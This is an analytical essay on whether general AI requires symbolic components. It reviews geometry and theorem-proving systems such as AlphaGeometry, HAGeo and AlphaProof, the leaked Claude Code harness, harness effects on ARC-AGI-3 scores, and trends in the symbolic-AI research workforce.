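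The chess network shows that training can provide much of the benefit of search without the network having to search during play. Developers still need a searching program to teach the network, and a network that only imitates its teacher is unlikely to become much better than it. Developers have kept search for the best possible play. Stockfish 17, which *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls the strongest chess engine, uses alpha-beta pruning, a classical method that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

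### How AlphaGeometry alternates deduction and construction

AlphaGeometry solves olympiad geometry problems with a symbolic deduction engine and a language model. The engine uses forward chaining, like the wiring program. It has rules about angles, circles and triangles, and some algebra for equations between lengths or angles. It derives every fact it can from the diagram, then stops. This is manageable with a fixed set of points, but many proofs need an extra point that the problem doesn't mention, and there are infinitely many to choose from.

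Suppose, for example, that the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB equals AC. Suppose also that the engine has a rule that two different triangles with matching sides have matching angles. It finds only one triangle, so it cannot apply the rule. The language model then proposes a new point, D, halfway between B and C. This creates triangles ABD and ACD, in which AB equals AC, BD equals CD, and AD is common to both. The engine can now apply its rule to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. On harder problems, the model and engine alternate, with the model adding one point at a time until the engine finds a proof or time runs out. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, the 2024 paper that introduced the system, assigns every step of deduction to the engine.

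The engine also made the training data. It started from random diagrams, deduced everything it could, and traced each fact back to the points its proof depended on. If a proof used a point that didn't appear in the statement of the theorem, that point became an example of a useful construction. This process produced 100 million training examples without using human proofs.

A year later, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) reported a much stronger version in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. They tested it on the geometry problems from the 2000 to 2024 International Mathematical Olympiads, split into 50 problems. The engine alone solved 16 and the full system solved 42, slightly more than an average gold medallist. Search over the model's suggestions also mattered. On 26 problems that required adding points to the diagram, the models solved two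 when limited to their most likely suggestion, and nine with 32 varied suggestions but no tree search.

The system failed largely where people had not written down what it needed. The formal language can't express six of the 50 problems, which involve inequalities or a variable number of points. Two others need advanced techniques, such as inversion, that the engine doesn't include. Whatever points the model proposes, the engine can draw only the conclusions that its rules allow. Expert systems were brittle in the same way, although in geometry experts could at least list most of the rules.

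Chervonyi and colleagues also found that their language models were quite capable of writing full proofs, not only suggesting points. They thought this meant models could potentially work without a symbolic engine. These models had trained on proofs that the engine wrote, so as in chess, the symbolic program may be unnecessary at run time because the models have already learned from its output.

### Geometry without a neural network

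Researchers have also removed the other half of the system. A classical alternative to step-by-step deduction is to turn a problem into equations. For example, a circle of radius 1 around the origin has a diameter from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). A point (x, y) lies on the circle if x² + y² − 1 = 0. The lines from that point to the ends of the diameter meet at a right angle if (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0. Multiplying out the second equation gives the first, so every such angle is a right angle. Wu's method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, systematically tests whether one equation follows from others when the answer is much less obvious.

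AlphaGeometry's developers had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems in their test set. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, retested it and solved 15. A laptop solved 14 of these within five seconds each. Two of the 15 were among the five problems that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve, so the two systems together solved 27.

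*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, December 2025) replaced the language model with a few rules of thumb. Its program, HAGeo, calculates the positions of everything in the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines crossing at one point or a midpoint falling on a circle. It then adds at most six points, chosen at random mostly from such places, and runs its deduction engine. If the engine fails, HAGeo discards the points and tries again, up to 4,096 times. The coincidences only suggest which points to add, and the engine still has to prove the result.

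| System | Neural network | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | no | 14 |
| Wu's method | no | 15 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine | no | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | yes | 24 or 25 |
| HAGeo's engine with random points | no | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | yes | 27 |
| HAGeo | no | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | yes | 30 |

(An average silver medallist would solve 22.9 of these problems and an average gold medallist 25.9.)

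The result for random points is the most surprising. The jump from 14 to 25 had seemed to come from a trained network, but random guesses did as well with an engine more than 20 times faster. Removing a part from a system shows how much that part contributes to that design, but not whether something else could do the same job. The same limit applies to experiments that remove the symbolic part.

Duan and colleagues point out that thirty fairly easy problems are not much of a test, so they assembled 409 with difficulty ratings. With roughly equal numbers of attempts, HAGeo solved 263, randomly placed points 204 and AlphaGeometry 177. AlphaGeometry ran with a narrower search than its developers had used, to fit on one machine. HAGeo solved only one of the 22 hardest problems, or two with four times as many attempts. Guessing works when a proof needs only a few well-placed points, but it works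 less well as problems get harder.

A trained network may therefore be more useful on hard problems, though this probably depends on the network. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) compares a small model trained on 100,000 geometry problems with two general models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as sources of suggestions for a symbolic solver. The general models brought only modest gains, mostly on problems that needed at most one extra point. Both were cheap, dated models by August 2026, so the comparison is weak evidence of how useful the best current LLMs' suggestions would be.

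The entry is "24 or 25" because Duan and colleagues found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs. The ninth step uses an unproved claim that three points lie on a line. Duan and colleagues suspect a software error. A symbolic engine guarantees its conclusions only if it is programmed correctly. For HAGeo, they had an olympiad gold medallist check the proofs by hand.

### How AlphaProof learns from Lean

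Proof assistants reduce this risk by checking every proof, whatever its source, with a small program that many people have examined. They also cover far more mathematics than a geometry engine. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, a DeepMind system modelled on AlphaZero that learns to write proofs in Lean.

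Lean checks each step of a proof and shows what remains to be proved. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the prover starts with a = 2m and b = 2n and must find a whole number k for which a + b = 2k. If the prover chooses m + n for k, Lean accepts the step and shows the remaining goal, 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A standard algebra command proves this and completes the proof. If the prover had chosen m × n instead, the remaining goal would have been 2m + 2n = 2mn. This is false for most numbers, so no sequence of valid steps could prove it.

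AlphaProof treats theorem proving as a single-player game. The position is the set of goals still to be proved, each proof step is a move, and the game is won when no goals remain. A network proposes steps and estimates how promising the remaining goals are, a tree search explores the proposals, and Lean applies or rejects each one. When the search finds a complete proof, training makes the network more likely to propose the steps that led there. Training doesn't reward a proof that only sounds convincing, though a human reader or another LLM might give it credit.

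Few practice problems existed in Lean, so the developers had an LLM translate many from ordinary mathematical language. Even a mistranslated problem is usable for practice, because it is still a precise question with an answer that Lean can check.

In AlphaProof, Lean provides the training signal, carries out each step of the search and checks the final answer. Its library also supplies knowledge, in the form of definitions and theorems that mathematicians have spent years writing. Even after training, AlphaProof needs Lean to determine what each step has achieved.

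### Olympiad gold in ordinary language

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 attempted the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad together. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a silver-medal result, one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into formal language beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in all.

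A year later, two systems reached gold without formal tools. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model worked entirely in natural language. Each received full marks on five of the six problems in the 2025 contest.

This is the clearest evidence against premise 3 in mathematics, the field where that premise should be easiest to defend. It shows that formal tools aren't necessary for a gold-medal score, since a network can read the problems and write correct proofs in English without a symbolic part at run time. Because the two years had different problems, and the later models were newer and probably much larger, the results don't show that natural language is a better medium than Lean.

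Formal proofs may have been used to train these models, either as data or in the rewards, but neither company has published its methods in full. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* notes that the earlier Lean and geometry systems relied heavily on symbolic verification, both to generate large training sets and to search. The 2025 results don't show whether developers of natural-language models no longer depend on symbolic verification or still depend on it during training.

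### Checking proofs that nobody has read

Human graders judged the 2025 solutions correct. Human grading is practical for a handful of olympiad proofs, for which the graders already know the answers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

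The model may well have found the arguments without symbolic help, but readers have very different reasons to believe them depending on how they were checked. A specialist can take months to check one difficult paper, and there are hundreds here. Lean can check a formal proof quickly, and the check works the same way whether a person, an LLM or a random process wrote the proof. Checking becomes more valuable as networks improve, because they can then produce more answers than people have time to read.

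Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, though, and that statement may not mean what its author intended. Lean's standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so users don't have to prove that the divisor isn't zero every time they divide. Someone who states a theorem about 1/x and forgets to exclude zero could therefore get a valid proof of a statement mathematicians wouldn't accept as a theorem. A reader who understands both the mathematics and the formal language can notice this, much as the Cyc team noticed that GPT-3 had a date touching an object. LLMs can also compare the formal statement with the intended one, but their comparison isn't guaranteed to be correct.

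Checking is also the easiest role to separate from the rest of the system. The network only has to write text that Lean can read, so nobody has to build Lean into it or design the two together. A need for checking therefore gives premise 3 little support.

### Training on a solver's work

Developers have used symbolic programs to train neural networks well beyond games and olympiads. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) surveys several attempts to teach LLMs to do what classical software does. In one, developers trained an LLM on derivations from a logic solver so that it could make similar ones. In others, they used plans from a classical planner, or complete records of a search, including the dead ends, so that the model would learn to back up and try something else.

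The survey also covers the opposite strategy, in which the LLM translates a problem into formal language and leaves the reasoning to a solver. The argument for this is that an LLM's small mistakes accumulate over many steps, as they do on the Tower of Hanoi. The weak point is the translation, because an error there can make the solver solve the wrong problem. In AlphaGeometry2, Google's Gemini formalised 33 of the 44 olympiad problems that the system's language could express.

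Solvers can also take up much of a system's running time. In *REASON*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured six neurosymbolic systems and found that the symbolic and probabilistic parts took between 35% and 64% of the running time. In AlphaGeometry, these parts took 63.8% of the time but did only 19.3% of the arithmetic. Today's AI chips suit the large, regular calculations of a neural network and handle the irregular steps of logic badly. Wan and colleagues propose a chip that would speed up the logic, so they have an interest in showing that it is a bottleneck. They also report that small hybrids match much larger LLMs on several reasoning tests, which is a good reason to build hybrids where cost matters but isn't evidence that a larger network couldn't do the same work.

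### Where nobody can write the rules

Symbolic methods suit Go, Euclidean geometry and formal proof because people can state the rules exactly and a program can check whether it has succeeded. AlphaGo Zero could search because its programmers could specify the position that follows from any move. Lean can provide a reward signal for training a network because it can check whether a proof is complete.

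For most of what people do, nobody has such rules. A manager deciding whom to hire can imagine how each candidate might turn out, but no program can compute what would follow from each choice, and it may never be clear whether the choice was right. A tree search could still use a network's predictions of what would happen next, but its conclusions would be only as good as those predictions, and a longer search would not correct a wrong prediction.

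This makes it hard to extend premise 3 from these cases to general AI. For tasks such as hiring decisions, there is no engine to add. Either networks will learn to do these tasks without one, or somebody will have to write rules like those Cyc's staff spent decades writing.

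## Does a model that writes and runs code count as symbolic AI?

Almost every AI product that does practical work contains explicit rules in the ordinary software around the model, though nobody has a symbolic engine for hiring decisions. If the surrounding software counts as a symbolic part, developers already add one to nearly everything they sell, and premise 3 is true. If it doesn't, the premise depends on planners, solvers and proof checkers, which far fewer systems use. In 2026, Gary Marcus argued that this software should count, after the source code of Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, leaked.

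### What a harness does

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding assistants. It defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The harness sends the model the request, the project's instructions and a list of available tools. The model can't act on the computer directly, so it outputs a structured tool call, such as one to run the test. The harness checks that its permission rules allow the call, runs the test, adds the output to the conversation and runs the model again. The model may then make calls to read a file, change a line and repeat the test. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. If the conversation gets too long for the model to process, the harness shortens it, for example by replacing the older parts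 with a summary.

### Marcus on Claude Code

Anthropic published the code by mistake on 31 March 2026. It had more than 500,000 lines, according to Infobae. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus described one 3,167-line piece, print.ts, as the kernel of the system. It is largely one if-then structure, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He thinks John McCarthy and Herbert Simon would have instantly recognised it as classical AI. He also thinks Anthropic wrote it because LLMs are too erratic to rely on for exact pattern matching.

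Marcus also argues that whenever a model calls code, it relies on symbolic AI for an important part of the work. On this view, Code Interpreter, the OpenAI feature that lets a model run Python, is neurosymbolic in the same way as AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. But he calls the symbolic code "a mess" and regards neurosymbolic AI as only a first step towards systems with explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world.

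But the if-then branches that fill ordinary programs, such as payroll software, differ from the rules in an expert system. An inference engine chose which of XCON's rules to apply, whereas in ordinary code the programmer fixes the order in which the computer tests each condition. Print.ts is only about 0.6% of the leaked code, and researchers who analysed that code describe its core as a simple loop that calls the model, runs tools and repeats.

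### What the 98.4% figure counts

*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the university MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi and University College London, includes a widely repeated estimate that 98.4% of Claude Code is operational infrastructure and only 1.6% is "AI decision logic". The estimate came from a community analysis of the leak, as Ruiz points out in *Claude Code shows that AI agents are more engineering than magic*, but Semafor and Infobae both presented it as the study's own finding.

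The percentages are shares of the harness's code. They exclude the model's weights because the leak didn't include the model. A program that did little more than pass messages to a capable model could have the same ratio as one that did most of the reasoning itself. According to Ruiz, the model in Claude Code interprets the task, makes sense of the code, plans and chooses the tools.

According to Liu and colleagues, most of the code does other jobs. It includes a permission system with seven modes, a five-layer process for shortening long conversations, four ways to add extensions, and software for handing work to other copies of the model. Some of this isn't symbolic, since the permission system includes a classifier trained on data.

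### Is all software symbolic AI?

In an interview that Infobae reported in November 2026, Marcus said that symbolic AI is really computer programming. If so, payroll software is symbolic AI, and so is the software that trains neural networks. Then no purely neural system has ever existed, and "general AI needs symbolic AI" means little more than that general AI will run on a computer. Marcus has also pointed out, correctly, that LLMs can't do a database's job as well as conventional database software can, but few people would call a database AI.

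A commenter in an online discussion of *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* made the same objection, saying that if giving a model a Python interpreter is a victory for symbolic AI, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022.

In *Learning and Reasoning with Model-Grounded Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Dandekar and Roy (2025) argue that an LLM is already a symbolic system, because words are symbols and the model manipulates them. They admit that words differ from the symbols of formal logic. But by their definition, scaling up an LLM is scaling up symbolic AI, so advocates of scaling and advocates of symbolic AI have nothing left to disagree about.

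A harness also contains little knowledge of the task, unlike XCON's rules. Claude Code's harness has permission rules and tools, but the knowledge of how to fix a program comes from the model. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July 2026 that his team deletes unnecessary instructions and code with each new model. He said nearly everything left, apart from the visual interface, is security, permissions and automatic checks on code, according to Infobae. His account fits Sutton's prediction that hand-built help becomes a burden as models improve, though it is one developer's description of his own product.

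When a model writes and runs a program, the program's content, including its method for solving the problem, comes from the network. The Python interpreter that runs a Tower of Hanoi program, for example, carries out the steps exactly but contains nothing about pegs or discs.

The explicit software around a model can still provide guarantees that training doesn't. In August 2024, OpenAI wanted a model to answer in an exact format, like a form with fixed fields. Training alone got it to 93% on OpenAI's test, and it reached 100% only when the developers added a rule that prevented any other format. Infobae gives the example of an assistant that handles refunds. The model may occasionally ignore a prompt that tells it never to refund more than $500, but it can't exceed a limit set in the payment software. This is a good argument for hard rules around AI systems, and one that Marcus has made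 for years.

Such rules still pose a problem for the argument that expertise in classical symbolic AI is needed. If any rule-based software counts as symbolic AI, premise 3 is true of today's agents, but premise 4 no longer follows, because ordinary software engineers can build that software. To support a forecast of delay, premise 3 must mean that general AI needs parts that only specialists in classical AI can build, and Claude Code's harness is poor evidence for that.

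### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

A harder case arose in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. Scores depend on both the games a model solves and the number of actions it takes compared with the number people needed. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

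Earlier models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%. Its successor, Astra, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every model and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why this matters. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6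 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without giving the model any knowledge of the games.

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage did the same. Astra's score on the Standard harness was 62.7%, which is the fair comparison and still a very large improvement. Astra's two headline scores also come from different settings for how long the model reasons, so the table gives both harnesses at each setting. It also includes two newer models, whose November 2026 results were reported by Infobae.

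| Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning off | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.9% | 99.1% |

The best score with the minimal harness rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% by November. The harness stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the models. This counts against the claim that agents improve because of the symbolic software around them, but it doesn't show that scaling was responsible, since developers may also have changed how they train the models. However, the choice of harness could change a single model's score by more than 30 points.

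### Who supplied the symbols?

Astra's notes look much like symbolic AI. In one game the player has to adjust coloured mechanisms, and ARC Prize quotes a plan Astra wrote for itself: `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`. The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, and the plan lists changes to two mechanisms in order. Another note, `rotate=(49,18)`, records the position of the rotation control. In a different game, Astra kept track of the turn, the player's position, the direction it faced and whether it was carrying anything.

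A note like `rotate=(49,18)` does much the same job as `up_s3` in the wiring program. Astra invented this shorthand as it played. ARC Prize hadn't given it the notation or the rules of the games, and the harness only saved the notes. The network read them and chose the next action without an inference engine, rather like a person doing algebra on paper.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates symbolic models of the world. He has a point, because he has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs such models, often against fierce opposition. But the result supports premise 1 much better than premise 3, because Astra appears to have produced the symbolic structure itself, whereas premise 3 requires developers to add it. The result is also hard to reconcile with his older argument that a network needs built-in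 machinery for variables.

How Astra acquired this ability is unclear. OpenAI might have trained it on the output of symbolic programs, as DeepMind did with AlphaGeometry, or built in something undisclosed. Marcus complained that little was known about how the system works and called his interpretation "VERY tentative". He said the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize stresses that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and doesn't claim that Astra is general AI.

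The notes may not be the main reason Astra succeeded, either. Its score rose sharply when the harness also preserved its private reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read. That reasoning may contain more of the same shorthand, or something different.

### Tests for calling a system neurosymbolic

The word "neurosymbolic" would be more informative if it applied only to systems that passed certain tests. One test is to remove the symbolic part, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero's search, or replace it with the simplest substitute, and see how performance changes. It also helps to ask whether a person or the model designed that part, since premise 3 is about what developers must add. For premises 4 and 5, the design must also have drawn on classical AI research, because otherwise a shortage of people trained in it would make no difference.

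An LLM would probably make more mistakes with very long numbers if its calculator were removed. People designed the calculator, but mechanical calculators are centuries older than AI. A system that calls a calculator therefore depends on symbol manipulation outside the network, but not on symbolic AI as a field.

MetricFF, the planner in the Tufts robot, is a much clearer case of symbolic AI. Specialists designed it, and it uses search heuristics from decades of planning research. Replacing it with GPT-5 would make the robot's planning much less reliable, since GPT-5 failed to plan the same game about one time in six. But the size of the loss depends on the model that replaces it. Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat the best classical planner on standard planning problems, so with some models a classical planner may be convenient rather than essential.

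A big harness is better compared with a very simple one than with none, because a model with no harness can only produce text. Mini-SWE-Agent is a harness with about 100 lines of code and a single tool, the command line. Barbaste and colleagues note that its scores on a standard set of programming tasks are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The comparison is rough, because the developers reported these scores themselves, for different models and at different times. But it suggests that most of a big harness serves purposes other than completing the task, such as safety, recovery from errors and cost control. The memory features that helped Astra so much are an exception.

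People design most harnesses, but they may not always need to. Barbaste and colleagues describe a system by Lin and colleagues that started with little more than a command line and used feedback from its attempts to revise its own harness. It reached 71.9% on the same set of programming tasks, and the resulting harness also worked with other families of models. The improvement came from better tools, better memory and better software between the model and its tools, while changes to the model's written instructions alone did not produce it.

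The evidence on classical research is more mixed. The eleven harnesses find relevant code with exact text search and programs that parse the code's grammar. None uses a neural network's vectors, so their developers preferred explicit methods even though a neural one was available. McCarthy also created the programming language Lisp for AI research, and later languages borrowed many of its features. But engineers can use these methods and languages without knowing where they came from, and Barbaste and colleagues describe harness building as an engineering discipline of loops, tools, permissions and memory.

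ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could build the symbolic part itself by writing and running code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. According to ARC Prize, it also built search algorithms and planners for other games.

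These programs use methods from classical AI, which Astra presumably learned from the text and code it trained on, but no specialist wrote the programs. Astra probably didn't need them to do well, because it scored 99.9% with a harness whose extra features were for memory. Such programs might be essential on harder problems. General AI would then need symbolic methods, but the model could write the programs itself if it could also tell when they were wrong. In the maze game, Astra could check a program by making a move and looking at the screen.

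## How the research workforce moved away from symbolic methods

If models come to write their own planners and solvers, a shortage of human specialists will matter less. Premise 4 is only that such a shortage exists or is coming, because students and jobs have moved to machine learning. That move is easy to confirm, but the shortage is harder to establish because most of the evidence concerns the share of AI research that uses symbolic methods, which can fall even as the number of people using them rises.

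Suppose a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 20,000 over twenty years, while the number working on logic, search or knowledge representation grows from 400 to 1,000. Their share falls from 40% to 5%, even though there are two and a half times as many of them. A student choosing a thesis topic will notice the falling share, but the number of specialists matters more to a company that wants to hire ten experts in planning.

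### The fall after 1986

The best evidence of falling numbers comes from the end of the expert-systems boom. The historian Thomas Haigh reports in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from its 1986 peak, bottomed out around 1999 and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s, by which time the community had changed. Two general conferences dominated the field in the 1980s, but researchers in the 2010s were spread across about a dozen, on subjects such as robots, neural networks and computer vision. The recovery in total attendance therefore doesn't mean symbolic AI recovered.

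Attendance probably exaggerates the loss of expertise, though. In the 1980s AI had spread to startups and to research groups inside large companies, and many of their staff presumably stopped attending once the products stopped selling. Universities changed more slowly. Haigh, a historian, has "seen no evidence" that AI courses disappeared or that established AI professors left in large numbers for other areas of computer science, though this is his judgement rather than a count. He does say that grants became harder to get, which affected opportunities for graduate students and postdocs. A field that keeps its professors but trains fewer successors shrinks only after a long delay, since a professor who was 35 in 1986 did not turn 75 until 2026.

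Senator examined paper titles at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and at its sister conference for AI systems in use, which began in 1989. The word "expert" appeared in 21 of 73 titles (29%) in the sister conference's first three years and in 16 of 86 (19%) from 1992 to 1996. At the main conference, expert systems disappeared from the titles altogether.

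But titles are a poor guide to methods. Of the 19 application papers in the main conference's Expert Systems category in 1983, only six had "expert" in their titles. Some of the later decline also came from researchers moving from one symbolic method to another. Around 1990 many took up case-based reasoning, in which a program looks up a similar past problem and adapts its solution.

Senator's recent figures are more dramatic. The main AAAI conference had one paper with "large language model" or "LLM" in its title in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. These figures show how quickly interest grew, but he gives no totals for those years, so they don't show what share of the conference's papers this was. They also don't show that anyone stopped working on symbolic AI, because a paper about connecting an LLM to a classical planner would probably have "LLM" in its title and be counted.

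### Two studies of what researchers write about

Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, tracked word use in the abstracts of every paper in the AI section of arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, up to November 2018. Among the 100 most common words, those associated with hand-written knowledge, such as "logic", "constraint" and "rule", declined the most. "Data", "network" and "performance" grew the most.

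The biggest shift away from symbolic AI was over by the early 2000s, about a decade before neural networks took off, so symbolic AI did not lose its leading position to deep learning or LLMs. Researchers first moved from rules to a mixture of learning methods, including Bayesian networks (which calculate how likely something is from the evidence) and support vector machines (which learn to sort examples into classes). Neural networks overtook these methods only after winning an image-recognition contest in 2012.

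Hao measured how often each word appeared per 1,000 words, so if the archive doubled in size and "logic" became half as frequent, researchers would still be using the word as many times as before. She notes that the archive's AI section goes back only to 1993 and contains a fraction of the field's work. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told her that every decade had brought a new dominant technique and that the 2020s should be no different. So far, no new technique has replaced neural networks, since LLMs are neural networks too.

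Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used the same archive on a much larger scale. They collected 1.84 million papers from all the sciences, posted up to August 2020, and identified those on AI by category and vocabulary. To work out what each abstract was about, they ran a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Topics typical of the AI section, which leans towards symbolic techniques, made up a falling share of the total, while computer vision and language grew. On two of the study's three measures, the variety of topics rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017.

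The AI section only roughly represents symbolic AI, because its topics include reinforcement learning, which now mostly uses neural networks, as well as theorem proving and automated reasoning. The three measures of variety also sometimes give conflicting results. One of them doesn't account for how many papers each topic attracts, and by that measure the most active organisations had been broadening their research.

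The number of papers on the AI section's topics almost certainly rose while their share fell. Of all the AI papers in the study's collection, 94% appeared after 2012, or nearly 16 for every earlier one. For a topic to have fewer papers after 2012 than before, its share would have had to fall by about 94%. That is very unlikely for the section's topics as a whole, since they were still among the most prominent in Klinger and colleagues' map of research from 2013 to 2016. Some of the rise may only reflect a growing habit of posting papers online, and the number of papers can grow without more people working on these topics.

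Companies researched a narrower range of topics than universities. They accounted for about 10% of participation in AI research, ten times their share in other subjects, and they concentrated on language, vision, search engines and computing for large networks. They did less research on the AI section's topics, and their work there was mostly on reinforcement learning. Google and Microsoft had some of the narrowest research profiles for their size, followed by leading American universities such as MIT and Stanford, although most of these individual estimates were not statistically significant.

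Klinger and colleagues don't claim to have shown that companies caused the narrowing. They also concede that some of the variety in academic research may have little value, because it comes from inertia or from a lack of skills and equipment for newer methods. Their data end before ChatGPT, so they describe how the field reached its present state but not how it has changed since.

### Doctorates and faculty jobs

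Current figures for training come mostly from the Taulbee survey, which the Computing Research Association conducts every year among North American computing departments. In 63 departments that reported every year, the number of computer science doctorates rose by 50.6% in five years to a record 1,351, according to the association's *Doctoral Programs*. These degrees date from the 2024–25 academic year, according to *Taulbee Survey 2025*. Future graduating classes may be smaller, since the number of new doctoral students fell by 15% in 2025.

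These totals cover all of computer science, but they show how far the symbolic share would have to fall before the number of new specialists each year fell too. The 63 departments awarded about 897 doctorates five years earlier. If 6% of those had gone to symbolic specialists, that would have been 54 people, and 4% would produce the same number today. (Both percentages are invented for the example.) So if the share had fallen by less than a third, the number of new specialists each year would still have grown.

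The survey's categories make the true share hard to find. Inside Higher Ed reported on an earlier edition in which 28% of new computing doctorates specialised in AI or machine learning, more than in any other area. That figure combines the two, so it counts students of automated planning together with those who train image generators. Someone who wrote a thesis on proving programs correct might well appear under software engineering, which was also among the five most popular areas.

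Counting AI degrees would not help much in measuring the move away from symbolic methods. The Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs* reports that only four of 136 departments had a separate AI doctorate in 2025, so nearly all AI researchers still take their doctorates in broader programmes.

Faculty job advertisements are another indirect measure. *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (Wills, 2023) found 423 institutions trying to fill 865 tenure-track positions in computer science for 2024. The edition for 2015 found the greatest demand in big data, security, and systems and networking. Wills warns that departments don't always hire in the areas they advertise.

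In an advertisement on the job board of the computing society ACM, Johns Hopkins University's engineering school says it hired 22 AI professors in the previous year. It invites applications in machine learning systems, AI policy and AI for science, with a fourth track for all other areas, such as language, vision and robotics. A specialist in symbolic methods such as logic could apply, but the school doesn't appear to be looking for one in particular.

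Testing premise 4 directly would require counting the people who publish each year at specialist conferences on knowledge representation, planning and satisfiability (whether any combination of true and false values makes a formula true). It would also require tracking their ages and how many of their students stay in the field. The doctoral totals and job advertisements cannot replace this count.

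Colelough found a rise in neurosymbolic papers, but many of the authors could be machine-learning researchers using a solver for the first time. In that case, more people can now connect a solver to a network, but perhaps no more can design a solver. The rise therefore doesn't establish that expertise in symbolic methods is growing.

### Why researchers moved

The simplest explanation is that learning worked better, as it did in speech recognition. Fred Jelinek, who directed IBM's statistical research on speech, joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. Researchers who saw learning get better results had good reason to change methods, so the shift can be explained without a later market failure.

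The success of neural networks also made them easier for other researchers to adopt. Klinger and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a successful method attracts money, which pays for data, equipment and software that make the next project using that method cheaper. Google and Facebook gave away the software that most researchers use to build neural networks. A doctoral student who chose networks could start with those tools, while one who chose an unusual symbolic design might have spent the first year writing their own.

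Hardware contributed to the shift away from symbolic methods. The computer scientist Sara Hooker has argued that ideas often win a "hardware lottery", succeeding partly because suitable machines happen to exist. Companies developed graphics chips for video games, and these turned out to be very good at the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks. Symbolic AI had its own machines in the 1980s, built to run the language Lisp, but they lost out to general-purpose workstations, whose makers had many more customers. Symbolic research could continue on general-purpose machines, but it never got a boost comparable to the one graphics chips gave neural networks.

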